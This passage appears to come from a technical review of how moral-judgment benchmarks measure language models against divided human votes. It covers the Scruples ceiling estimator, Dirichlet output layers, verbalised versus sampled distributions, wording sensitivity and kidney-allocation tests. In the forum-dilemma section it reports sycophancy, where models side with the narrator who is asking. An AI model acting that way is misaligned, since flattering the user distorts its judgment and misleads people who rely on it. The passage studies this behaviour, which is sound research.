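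A tester could also vary the number of votes per item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones. But it also found that models often underestimate disagreement on the items where ratings are most opposed, so using a model to choose the items would miss some of those that most need extra votes. The tester could instead collect five votes on every item and ask for more when those votes differ. That would miss only the 9% of 60/40 items on which all five people agree.

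### Why human performance is a misleading ceiling

Benchmarks often report how well people do so that readers can judge how much models could improve. On contested items, human performance is too low a target, because a model can outscore individual annotators by siding with the majority more consistently.

Human performance is even harder to use with distributional scores. A person normally gives one answer, and treating that answer as a prediction with 100% confidence makes the cross-entropy infinite whenever anyone disagrees. Lourie and colleagues point out that people struggle to state a whole distribution, and that pooling enough people to form a good one can cost too much. They therefore estimate the score of an oracle, an imagined predictor that knows the true split of opinion on each item but not which votes were sampled. The oracle is equivalent to pooling infinitely many people.

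Baan and colleagues criticised expected calibration error using an oracle that predicted the observed vote shares, so it always matched the observed majority. The oracle in Scruples doesn't always match it, because the majority in a sample of eight can differ from the majority in the community.

### The BEST estimator

Nobody can observe the true splits, so Lourie and colleagues estimate the oracle's score from the votes. They call this estimate the BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus) performance.

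1. It treats the votes on item i as N_i independent draws from the community's true split p_i, so the counts follow a multinomial distribution, the equivalent of the binomial for more than two answers.
2. It assumes that the true splits of all the items come from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how common each possible split is. Its parameters, α, behave like votes cast before the real ones.
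3. It chooses the α that makes the observed votes on the whole dataset most probable.
4. It adds the votes on each item to α. The new Dirichlet distribution describes which true splits are plausible for that item.
5. It draws a split for each item from that distribution, scores it as a prediction against the observed votes, and averages the scores over 2,000 to 10,000 repetitions.

For example, suppose there are two answers and the fitted α is (1, 1), which makes every split equally likely before the votes come in. If five of eight annotators answer "wrong", the new distribution is Dirichlet(6, 4), with an average share of 0.60 for "wrong". The oracle's expected cross-entropy is 0.714. A predictor given the eight votes could report 0.625 and get 0.662. The oracle scores worse because it is given only the community's split, which eight votes rarely reproduce exactly.

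Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes, for which they could compute the oracle's real score. The table gives the relative error of the estimate.

| Simulation | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits and votes like those in the Anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Only three annotators per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| True splits that don't follow a single Dirichlet distribution | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

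The estimator is therefore accurate even with few votes, and even when the assumed shape of the splits is wrong. But it assumes that votes are independent and that the number of votes on an item is unrelated to the answers. The simulations didn't test either assumption. The second fails if controversial stories attract more comments, or if a tester collects extra votes on disputed items.

Dependent votes would make the estimated ceiling too high. If early comments sway later ones, a thread can reach near-unanimity on a story that divides the community. The estimator would count this as genuine agreement that the oracle can predict, but a model given only the story has no information about which way the first commenters leaned.

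The ceiling for macro F1 also isn't a strict maximum. The oracle always picks the most likely verdict, which Lourie and colleagues acknowledge isn't optimal for every metric. Macro F1 gives each verdict equal weight, so picking rare verdicts slightly more often could raise the score.

### How far the 2020 models fell short

Lourie and colleagues report the following scores on the test sets of Scruples. "Best model" is the highest score among versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

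| | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | – | 0.693 | – |
| Best model | 1.030 | 0.305 | 0.566 | 0.783 |
| Human performance | – | 0.490 | – | 0.804 |
| BEST ceiling | 0.742 | 0.707 | 0.498 | 0.846 |

These models are from 2020 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The ceilings depend only on the votes, so they still apply to anyone who uses the same test sets and metrics.

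On the Dilemmas, the best model scored 0.021 below human performance in macro F1 but 0.063 below the ceiling, so comparing the model only with humans makes the task look closer to solved than it is. On the Anecdotes, humans scored 0.490 and the ceiling was 0.707, so a model could clearly outscore people and still have plenty of room to improve.

On both datasets, the best model covered about two thirds of the distance from a guess that gives every option equal probability to the cross-entropy ceiling. This overstates its performance on the Anecdotes, because more than half of all votes there blame the other person. A predictor that ignored the stories and always gave the overall vote shares would have a cross-entropy of about 1.13, assuming that stories with few and many comments have similar shares on average. Measured from that score, the best model covered only about a quarter of the distance.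 Lourie and colleagues list 1.609 for their own label-frequency baseline, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation, so the comparison needs checking against the raw votes. The Dilemmas don't have this problem, because the researchers paired the actions at random and neither position is more likely to contain the worse one.

Lourie and colleagues conclude that models in 2020 had more trouble following complex stories than making basic ethical judgments. The larger gap on the Anecdotes fits that explanation, but it would also fit if commenters influenced one another, which could make the ceiling for the Anecdotes unattainable. Such influence is less likely among the paid workers who judged the Dilemmas.

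### Human samples as a yardstick

Baan and colleagues used 20-vote samples as nearly ideal models on ChaosNLI, which provides a target without assuming how splits are distributed. The KL divergence from the first sample's error distribution was 0.688 for RoBERTa, 0.611 for RoBERTa after temperature scaling, and only 0.004 for the second sample.

Baan and colleagues stress that the models' figures are 150 to 170 times the human figure, but this ratio is easy to misread because two random samples of the same size will have similar error distributions whether they predict well or badly. Even two samples of three votes would have similar error distributions, although each would predict the crowd's votes poorly. The informative result is that RoBERTa made many large errors that the 20-vote samples did not.

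The standard a model must meet also depends on the sample size. On an item with a 60/40 split, the vote shares in a 20-vote sample typically differ from those in the full 100 by about 0.08, compared with about 0.04 for a 50-vote sample. A model could therefore meet the 20-vote standard but not the 50-vote one. The samples also have a small advantage over the model because their votes are among the 100 used for scoring.

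The method needs many votes on every item, so it wouldn't work on most Scruples stories. BEST works with a few votes per item, but only if its assumptions hold. A tester with many votes could use both and check whether the results match.

### Who the annotators are

More votes reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for an unrepresentative group of voters. Forum commenters choose which stories to answer. Suppose a community splits evenly on a story, and those who blame the author are twice as likely to comment. The votes will then tend towards 67/33 instead of 50/50, however many people comment.

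Influence between commenters also limits the value of extra votes. Under the survey formula for correlated votes, any number of votes is worth at most 1/r independent votes, where r is the correlation between any two. If r is 0.1, the limit is ten independent votes, and the standard error on a story with a 60/40 split never falls below about 0.15. Adding votes from language models does not easily solve this problem, because their votes can be correlated too. Kohli tested a panel of nine leading models on language inference in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

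ETHICS avoids the forum's problems in its short scenarios by using paid workers, but they came from only a few English-speaking countries. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* reports a test of cultural influence in which ten English-speaking workers from India relabeled each short commonsense item in the test set. Their majority verdict matched the original label on 93.9% of items. The paper suggests that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings rather than moral differences.

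The 93.9% describes the majority of ten people, so it doesn't show how often an individual agreed. If each worker independently matched the label 74% of the time, the majority of ten would match it about 94% of the time. The same figure could arise if all ten workers accepted the label on 94% of items and rejected it on the rest. The vote counts for each item would distinguish these cases. A filter had also already removed the items on which the original workers disagreed, so the result can't show how closely the two groups would agree on contested items.

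## Telling a model's own doubt from the crowd's disagreement

A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60 may be certain that 60% of people would call the action wrong. Or it may expect nearly everyone to agree, but not understand the story well enough to predict their verdict. Scores such as cross-entropy and total variation distance can't distinguish these cases, because the only model output they use is the 0.60. Researchers call people's disagreement aleatoric uncertainty and the model's own doubt epistemic uncertainty.

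### An output layer that predicts a range of splits

Lourie and colleagues point out that the usual last layer of a classifier, the softmax, can't express this difference, because it turns the model's raw score for each answer, z_j, into a single probability. They tried a Dirichlet-multinomial layer on Scruples instead. It uses the same Dirichlet distribution as their BEST estimator, but the model produces separate parameters for every item:

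α_j = e^(z_j)

These parameters behave like imaginary votes. Their proportions give the split the model expects, and their total, A, sets how firmly it expects that split. The mean probability of answer j is α_j / A, exactly what a softmax would have given. If m is that mean, the standard deviation is

√(m(1 − m) / (A + 1))

Suppose a model predicts the share of people who would answer "wrong" using a beta distribution with parameters of 60 for "wrong" and 40 for "not wrong". The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the model is confident that opinion is divided. With parameters of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is still 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.35, and the model assigns a 61% probability to at least four fifths of people giving the same answer.

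Training adjusts the parameters to make the observed votes as probable as possible. For N votes, of which Y_j went to answer j, the standard likelihood is

P(Y) = [Γ(N + 1) × Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] × Π [Γ(Y_j + α_j) / (Γ(Y_j + 1) × Γ(α_j))]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, so that Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n. The Scruples paper prints Γ(N) and Γ(Y_j) where the standard formula has Γ(N + 1) and Γ(Y_j + 1). Since Γ(0) is undefined, the printed version fails whenever an answer has no votes. The error doesn't affect how the layer learns, because those terms depend only on the votes.

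The formula can be applied one vote at a time. With parameters of 60 and 40, the first vote is "wrong" with probability 60/100. If it is, the probability that the next vote is also "wrong" rises only to 61/101. With parameters of 0.6 and 0.4, one "wrong" vote raises the probability from 0.60 to 1.6/2, or 0.80, because smaller parameters represent more doubt about how the crowd is split, so one vote shifts the estimate more. The two sets of parameters therefore give very different predictions for a typical Scruples story with eight votes.

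| Result of eight votes | Parameters 60 and 40 | Parameters 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| all eight agree, either way | 2% | 42% |
| five "wrong", three "not wrong" | 27% | 8% |

If the votes split five to three, the likelihood is higher under the large parameters, and if they are unanimous, it is higher under the small ones. A softmax would have the same loss in both columns. The layer needs several votes on an item to learn this difference, because the probability of a single vote is α_j / A, which is 0.60 either way. A dataset that keeps only majority verdicts, such as ETHICS, can't train the layer to make this distinction.

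The layer learns how much the votes vary among stories that look alike to the model, which isn't always the same as the model's doubt. If early commenters sway later ones, similar stories can end up with large majorities on opposite sides, and the layer will learn small parameters for them even if the community is evenly divided on each. The likelihood also doesn't force the parameters to shrink on a story unlike those in the training data, where doubt would be most appropriate. The training comparisons on Scruples can't show whether the spread around the mean is right, because macro F1 and cross-entropy use only the mean split.

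Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, separated annotators' disagreement from uncertainty about the language models in the evaluation instead of in the models themselves. They tested whether three language models recognise the moral values in a text, using more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 annotators. They fitted a statistical model with one component for each source of uncertainty, and did not treat the majority label as the truth. The method works on models that a tester can't retrain.

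### Whether low confidence flags contested posts

An ordinary model might simply be less confident where people disagree. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* tested this on the roughly 1,000 contested forum posts that ETHICS leaves unlabelled, measuring how well three models' uncertainty distinguished them from clear posts. It reported the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a model was less sure about a randomly chosen contested post than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

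BERT-large scored 58%, RoBERTa-large 69% and ALBERT-xxlarge 56% at telling closely divided posts from nearly unanimous ones. The task should have been fairly easy, because ETHICS leaves out the posts in between. The same models matched the label on 85% to 90% of the ordinary commonsense test items, so their accuracy on clear cases evidently didn't make them good at identifying unclear ones.

The training data may explain much of this. The models learned from single verdicts on items that had passed an agreement filter, so nothing in their training linked low confidence to disagreement. They could also be unsure about a clear post because it was long or complicated. Falk and Lapesa's results support the first explanation, because their model was better at identifying divisive posts when it learned from vote shares instead of majority labels. Even then, its entropy was only loosely related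 to the annotators' entropy. All these models date from 2020 or earlier and are classifiers, which output a probability for each verdict directly.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a chat model

A present-day chat model writes text, so a tester first has to decide how to get a distribution out of it.

| Method | What the tester does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | reads the probability of each answer as the model's next token | how strongly the model leans towards each answer in its own reply |
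| Repeated sampling | asks the same question many times and counts the answers | how much the model's own verdict varies |
| Verbalised distribution | asks the model to write a percentage for each answer | the model's forecast of the crowd, if the prompt asks about people |

A token is a word or a piece of one. To use token probabilities, the tester labels the answers with letters and ends the prompt where a letter should come next. One run of the model then gives the whole distribution over the answers. Hu and colleagues found that the answer letters received nearly all the probability, with a total of 0.98 even for a very small model. The method is less practical when an answer is longer than one token, and many companies reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens.

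Repeated sampling doesn't require access to token probabilities. If the model immediately replies with a letter at a temperature of 1, sampling estimates the same quantity as token probabilities, with added sampling error. Other temperatures change the shares by the same formula as temperature scaling. At 0.4, a verdict with a token probability of 0.60 appears in 73% of answers, and one with 0.90 appears in 99.6%. The result therefore depends on both the model and the temperature the tester chose, and that choice can change how models rank. Of the ten models that Russo and colleagues sampled, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the furthest from the human votes at temperature 0 but tied for fourth closest at temperature 1.

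A model can give a verbalised distribution in a single reply. Hu and colleagues tell the model that it is a group of people with certain characteristics and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option. The percentages must be whole numbers that add up to 100.

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also has models write out a probability for each answer, but its prompt asks how confident the model is in each one. That suits its purpose of testing whether a model knows the answer to a factual question. On a moral item, a reply of "60% wrong, 40% not wrong" would look the same in a results file under either prompt, but it would be a forecast of the crowd's answers if the prompt asked how people would judge the item, and a report of the model's own doubt if the prompt asked how confident it was.

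### A firm verdict and a divided crowd

A person can be sure that an action was wrong and still know that many people would defend it. Similarly, a model might answer "wrong" in all 100 samples on an item that 60% of people judged wrong, yet correctly forecast that 60% when asked. Its total variation distance from the crowd would be 0.40 by repeated sampling and zero by its verbalised distribution. The 0.40 describes the model's own verdicts and isn't evidence that it can't predict the disagreement.

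Russo and colleagues, for example, instruct the model to be "an impartial moral evaluator" and decide whether the behaviour was acceptable. They don't ask it what other people would say. The gap they found between models and people therefore shows that the models' verdicts vary less or lean differently, but their procedure didn't test whether the models know how people's judgments split.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both the variability of models' sampled answers and the distributions models gave when asked for one directly, using 258 psychology experiments, some of them on moral judgment. With repeated sampling at temperature 1, GPT-5.2's answers showed 72% of the variability found among human participants, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the directly stated, or verbalised, distribution was closer to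 the human answers than ten sampled answers were in 91% of text experiments. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, the median distance from the human answers was 0.11 for the verbalised distribution and 0.29 for the samples.

Part of that gap comes from using only ten samples. Even ten answers drawn at random from a crowd split 60/40 would differ from the true split by an average total variation distance of 0.12. But sampling error can't explain why the model's answers varied so little.

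Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more varied. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B chose from a very narrow set of travel destinations when asked for one at a time, at temperatures of both 0.2 and 1.0. It spread its probability over 34 or 35 destinations in a single reply when asked for a distribution instead.

### Comparisons of the methods

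Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, first told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds, and ignorance couldn't explain the gap because the odds were in the prompt. When the model wrote the odds out as a distribution, they were much closer.

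They also tried a variation on sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in a row in one reply. The model can then see its earlier answers and balance them, which it can't do when asked 30 separate times. On the coin, this worked about as well as writing the distribution.

They then compared the methods on opinion surveys and on people's interest in books, asking models to predict the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' predictions and the groups' real answers.

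| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Giving every answer the same probability, which requires no knowledge, would have scored a distance of 0.363. All three models did worse than this when scored by token probabilities and better when scored by verbalised distribution. Much of GPT-4's error came from overly concentrated token probabilities, since temperature scaling cut its distance from 0.550 to 0.273. Scaling helped Llama 3 70B much less, reducing its distance from 0.495 to 0.469. Sampling error also raises the distances in the middle column, because even 30 answers drawn from the group's true distribution would be off by 0.115.

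A verbalised distribution is better than these alternatives, but not especially good. On the surveys and books for which people also guessed the groups' answers, the human guesses had an average distance of 0.250 from those answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. In half of the conditions behind these averages, the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions. Forecasts might be worse in a moral test without such examples.

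Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison on SimBench. For every instruction-tuned model they tried, verbalised distributions beat token probabilities, which often scored well below a uniform guess. Token probabilities worked reasonably well for base models, so they used them there and used verbalised distributions for the tuned models.

That choice affects how to read their finding that tuning helps on questions where people agree and hurts where they are closely divided. The two models in each of the 13 pairs differ in how their distributions were measured as well as in training. Using token probabilities for every model would probably have made the tuned models look even worse on divided questions, since tuning tends to concentrate those probabilities on one or two answers. But the level of agreement below which tuning starts to hurt could well be different.

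The best method also depends on how a model was trained. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models matched human responses more closely when they verbalised a distribution than when they were sampled repeatedly. Models trained on data from behavioural experiments tended to show the opposite pattern. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to write out a distribution. Such a model is trained to answer as one participant at a time, so its answers vary as participants' answers do, but it has had little training in describing a population.

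None of these comparisons is mainly about moral verdicts, and all three methods have known weaknesses. Pham, Qu and colleagues note in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* that small differences in how the options are worded can change token probabilities, that sampling takes a lot of compute and depends on the prompt and settings, and that verbalised distributions are often miscalibrated.

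### Doubt about the forecast itself

A verbalised distribution brings back the ambiguity that the Dirichlet layer was meant to remove. A model that writes "60% wrong" may be predicting that 60% of people would call the act wrong, or it may only be unsure which verdict a unanimous crowd would give.

Asking a model for its forecast several times can help separate its own doubt from the crowd's disagreement. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, had a model write ten forecasts of the annotators' ratings for each item. They measured the average distance between the forecasts, which they call prediction diversity, separately from the spread within any one forecast. If ten forecasts all put "wrong" near 60%, the model is consistently predicting disagreement. If six put it at 90% and four at 15%, the average is also 60%, but each forecast predicts a fairly united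 crowd. The average corresponds to the mean in the Dirichlet layer, and the diversity corresponds to the standard deviation.

On the competition's datasets, diversity was higher on items whose forecasts were further from the annotators' ratings, so it gave some indication of when to distrust a forecast. It can't reveal every error, because a model may write the same wrong split ten times.

Averaging the ten forecasts also made them more accurate on all four datasets. On sarcasm, for example, the Wasserstein distance fell from 1.00 to 0.91. Averaging could not have increased the distance, because an average of several forecasts is never farther from the crowd than the forecasts are on average. The size of the gain depends on how much the forecasts differ. Having another model judge the reasoning behind the ten forecasts and pick the best one brought no consistent gain.

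### Verdicts that change with the wording

Repeated sampling with a fixed prompt can make a model look more decided than it is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested this by having a language model rewrite its forum dilemmas while keeping each conflict the same. Some rewrites changed a trivial detail or removed a sentence. Others retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. On a smaller set, the researchers kept the story unchanged but asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the same instructions into the system message, the part of the input that sets a model's general behaviour.

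The table shows how often the verdict changed. The first column of figures is the share of stories on which three identical runs didn't all agree.

| Model | Identical runs | Trivial edits | Change of narration | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
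| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four when the prompt stayed the same, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved. A tester who only repeated the same prompt would have concluded that it had almost no doubt. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the smaller set had equal numbers of stories for each of four verdicts. It therefore contained more of the stories on which GPT-4.1 blamed everybody or nobody, and those verdicts change most easily. Even so, measuring a model's own doubt requires varying the prompt as well as repeating it.

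Rewrites that added a sentence meant to influence the verdict changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody, but they blamed the man when the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

Longer reasoning didn't remove the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the smaller set.

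A model's variation over repeated answers partly predicts which verdicts will change with the wording. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the analysis that kept the two sets of answers separate, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. Verdicts changed far more often when a model had first blamed nobody (54%) than when it had blamed the other person (8.9%). These categories are the models' own verdicts, and a story on which a model blames nobody didn't necessarily divide the commenters, so the difference doesn't show that models waver where people disagree.

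Removing the instructions and giving the models only the story caused the largest change. Verdicts differed from the original in 55% of cases, and the share that put the narrator at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice, and 21% gave no verdict at all. Some of the 55% reflects the difficulty of sorting free text into five verdicts, since two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed on only 66% of them. Still, a distribution of verdicts obtained by forcing a choice may poorly predict what the same model tells someone who simply describes a quarrel.

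## How language models score on clear and contested cases

Language models usually match people's moral verdicts closely when nearly everyone agrees, and less closely when people are divided. Researchers have found this pattern with forum stories, organ allocation and survey questions. However, part of the drop comes from how the scores are calculated, so even a model that understood the contested items well could score lower on them.

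### Forum dilemmas with every vote kept

Russo and colleagues used 1,618 dilemmas, with 51,776 votes, drawn from 22,451 forum posts from the second half of 2024. They had GPT-4o-mini retell the posts, then asked it three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum. They kept the 7.2% that it never flagged as resembling one.

The retelling removed a bias from the results. On the original posts, models' answers were close to the votes when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator (a KL divergence of 0.12), but further from them when over 90% blamed the narrator (above 0.35). After the retelling, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14. Russo and colleagues attribute the original difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the person they are talking to.

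The table gives the average gap between each model's share of "acceptable" answers and the commenters' share, with the models sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| o1 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |
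| Council of all ten | 0.22 |

The paper's main text gives a gap of 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models, which doesn't quite match this breakdown. The council draws each answer from a randomly chosen model, so if six models always answer "acceptable" and four always answer "unacceptable", its answers will split about 60/40. Asking models to answer as forum users with particular demographic traits gave gaps of 0.27 to 0.29, no better than the GPT models without such instructions.

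All the models came close to the votes on dilemmas with a consensus level above 0.9. Near an even split, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models, and even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time. Russo and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that this verdict was usually "acceptable", but they left that out of the published version. The two versions also contradict each other on which verdict was more common among commenters, so it is unclear which way the models lean.

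### What a constant answer would score

These gaps are easier to interpret when compared with those of two simple strategies. One gives a 50/50 split on every dilemma. The other always assigns 100% to the majority verdict. If the consensus level is c, the first has a gap of c − 0.5 and the second a gap of 1 − c.

| Consensus level | Always 50/50 | Always the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0–0.10 | 0.40–0.50 |
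| 0.6–0.7 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.30–0.40 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.30–0.40 | 0.10–0.20 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.40–0.50 | 0–0.10 |
| Average | about 0.25 | about 0.25 |

The averages are based on the assumption that consensus levels are spread evenly within each band. Each band has 323 or 324 dilemmas.

The GPT models' average gap of 0.25 is therefore no better than that of a constant 50/50 answer, and most of the other models did worse. The average alone is not evidence that a model can predict how people will split. However, the results by consensus level show that the models did respond to the dilemmas. They did well on the clearest ones, where a constant 50/50 answer would have a gap of at least 0.40.

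The last column shows the same pattern that Russo and colleagues found. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of at most 0.10 on the clearest dilemmas and at least 0.40 on the most divided ones, so certainty alone makes the gap grow with disagreement. The pattern shows that the models' verdicts varied far less than people's, but it doesn't show that the models understood the contested dilemmas less well.

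The GPT models were not quite certain enough to repeat one verdict every time on dilemmas near an even split. Their gap there was 0.34, while a model that always repeats one verdict would have a gap of at least 0.40. If 0.34 applies to the whole of the lowest band, their gap averaged about 0.23 over the other four bands, where the dilemmas are clearer. That is somewhat worse than the 0.20 they would have averaged by always siding with the majority, but better than the 0.30 for a constant 50/50 answer.

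### Prompting with value profiles

Russo and colleagues suspected that models give uniform verdicts because they draw on too few values. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of value mentions in the models' explanations, while the commenters' top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. The researchers tried to widen the models' range of values with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling.

They first reduced 3,783 value expressions from the explanations to a list of 60 values, such as autonomy, loyalty and privacy. They then estimated how often commenters invoke each value on each topic. For every human vote on a dilemma, they drew a random profile of values from the distribution for the dilemma's topic and told the model to judge by that profile. One profile might put most of its weight on family and loyalty, and the next on privacy. The profiles don't specify which verdict commenters gave.

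The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the council to 8 with the profiles. The paper reports this as a 64.3% improvement, which is the relative reduction in the gap.

To produce this result, the profiles must have varied the model's verdicts more on the dilemmas that divided people. More variation on every dilemma would reduce the gap on divided dilemmas but increase it on clear ones, and with a 50/50 answer everywhere the gap would average 25 points. Profiles based on the six broad concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment, brought no improvement.

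The size of the gain is less certain. It depends on a setting, α, that controls how far the values for one topic can differ from the overall frequencies. The gap was 18.2 points with α at 1, 8.0 at 10 and 14.2 at 50, and the headline figure uses the best of the five settings tried. The better estimate is probably the one from 300 new dilemmas not used to build the list of values, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a reduction of 54.2%.

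On the most contested dilemmas, the reported gap fell from 31 points to 5, which is surprisingly low for the number of answers collected. Each dilemma has 32 votes on average, so the model answers each one about 32 times. Even if its chance of answering "acceptable" exactly matched the human vote share, random variation would put its share of "acceptable" answers off by about 7 points on average on a closely divided dilemma. An average gap of 5 points would require about twice as many answers per dilemma, or a calculation in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

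Most users see only one reply, so Russo and colleagues also combined several profiles into a single explanation that covers different views. They asked 100 people to compare these explanations with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. The participants rated the combined explanations as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 out of 7, compared with 4.11), but preferred them overall only 51.6% of the time.

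### Choosing who gets a kidney

A model can also disagree with people on contested cases because it weighs the considerations differently. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested for this with imaginary patients who need the same donated organ. They compared human answers from earlier experiments with answers from nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

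The first experiment has 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. In nine pairs the patients differ in only one of these, and in five they differ in at least two. Each model answered all 14 pairs 60 times at temperature 1. The table shows how often the respondents made the less popular choice, and covers eight of the models.

| Respondents | Share of less popular choices |
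|---|---|
| Humans | 17.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57% |
| GPT-4o | 2.98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.19% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24% |

For the models, a "less popular" answer is apparently one that the model itself chose less often. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer, while most people preferred the one with more. If it had opposed the human majority every time on even one pair, those answers would make up 7.1% of its total, more than the 6.19% in the table. The figures therefore measure how much each model's choices varied, and a low figure doesn't mean the model agreed with most people.

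Another experiment separated clear cases from controversial ones. In the clear cases, one patient was better off on every attribute. Over 90% of the 150 human respondents typically agreed on these cases, and the models chose the same patient. In the controversial cases, different attributes favored different patients. On several of these, most models preferred the patient that the majority of respondents rejected.

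These models did worse on contested cases under a majority target too, so certainty can't be the whole explanation. According to Dickerson and colleagues, the models gave more weight than people did to the expected years of life gained and to serious crimes, and less to time on the waiting list. In a separate set of 28 comparisons, both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the patients' drinking and general health. People also tended to favour the young, but many made an exception for a heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

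A model with fixed priorities of this kind will agree with people whenever the attributes all favor the same option. When the attributes conflict, more varied answers might bring how often it chooses each option closer to how often people do, but they wouldn't correct its priorities.

### Coin flips and fine-tuning

Models might give one-sided answers because the test forces them to choose. To check this, Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, flipping a coin. People used this option across most of the pairs, whereas the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models but much less often than people.

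The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other ways of declining to choose, including "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models still rarely chose these options, though the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answers, changed this behaviour considerably. The researchers used 40 decisions from each of 132 people. They fine-tuned four smaller models on the first 30 from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. The table gives the percentage of individual decisions that each model predicted correctly.

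| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |

A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 77.6% with two options and 64.4% with the coin flip included. Qwen 3 14B did about as well, so its remaining errors may be hard for any method to avoid. The prompt describes the patients but not the person deciding, so no method can predict every decision when people disagree about a pair.

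None of the models flipped a coin before fine-tuning, but all did so fairly often afterwards. Over 60% of these coin flips came on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues count both results as failures, but a model could produce such figures while perfectly matching the distribution of human answers. Suppose that, for each pair of patients, a quarter of people flip a coin and the model does so a quarter of the time. Three quarters of the model's coin flips will come on decisions where the person chose a patient, and it will miss three quarters of the cases where the person flipped a coin. Comparing the models' coin-flip rates with people's on each pair would better test whether the models learned which cases make people hesitate.

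### Instruction tuning on agreed and divided questions

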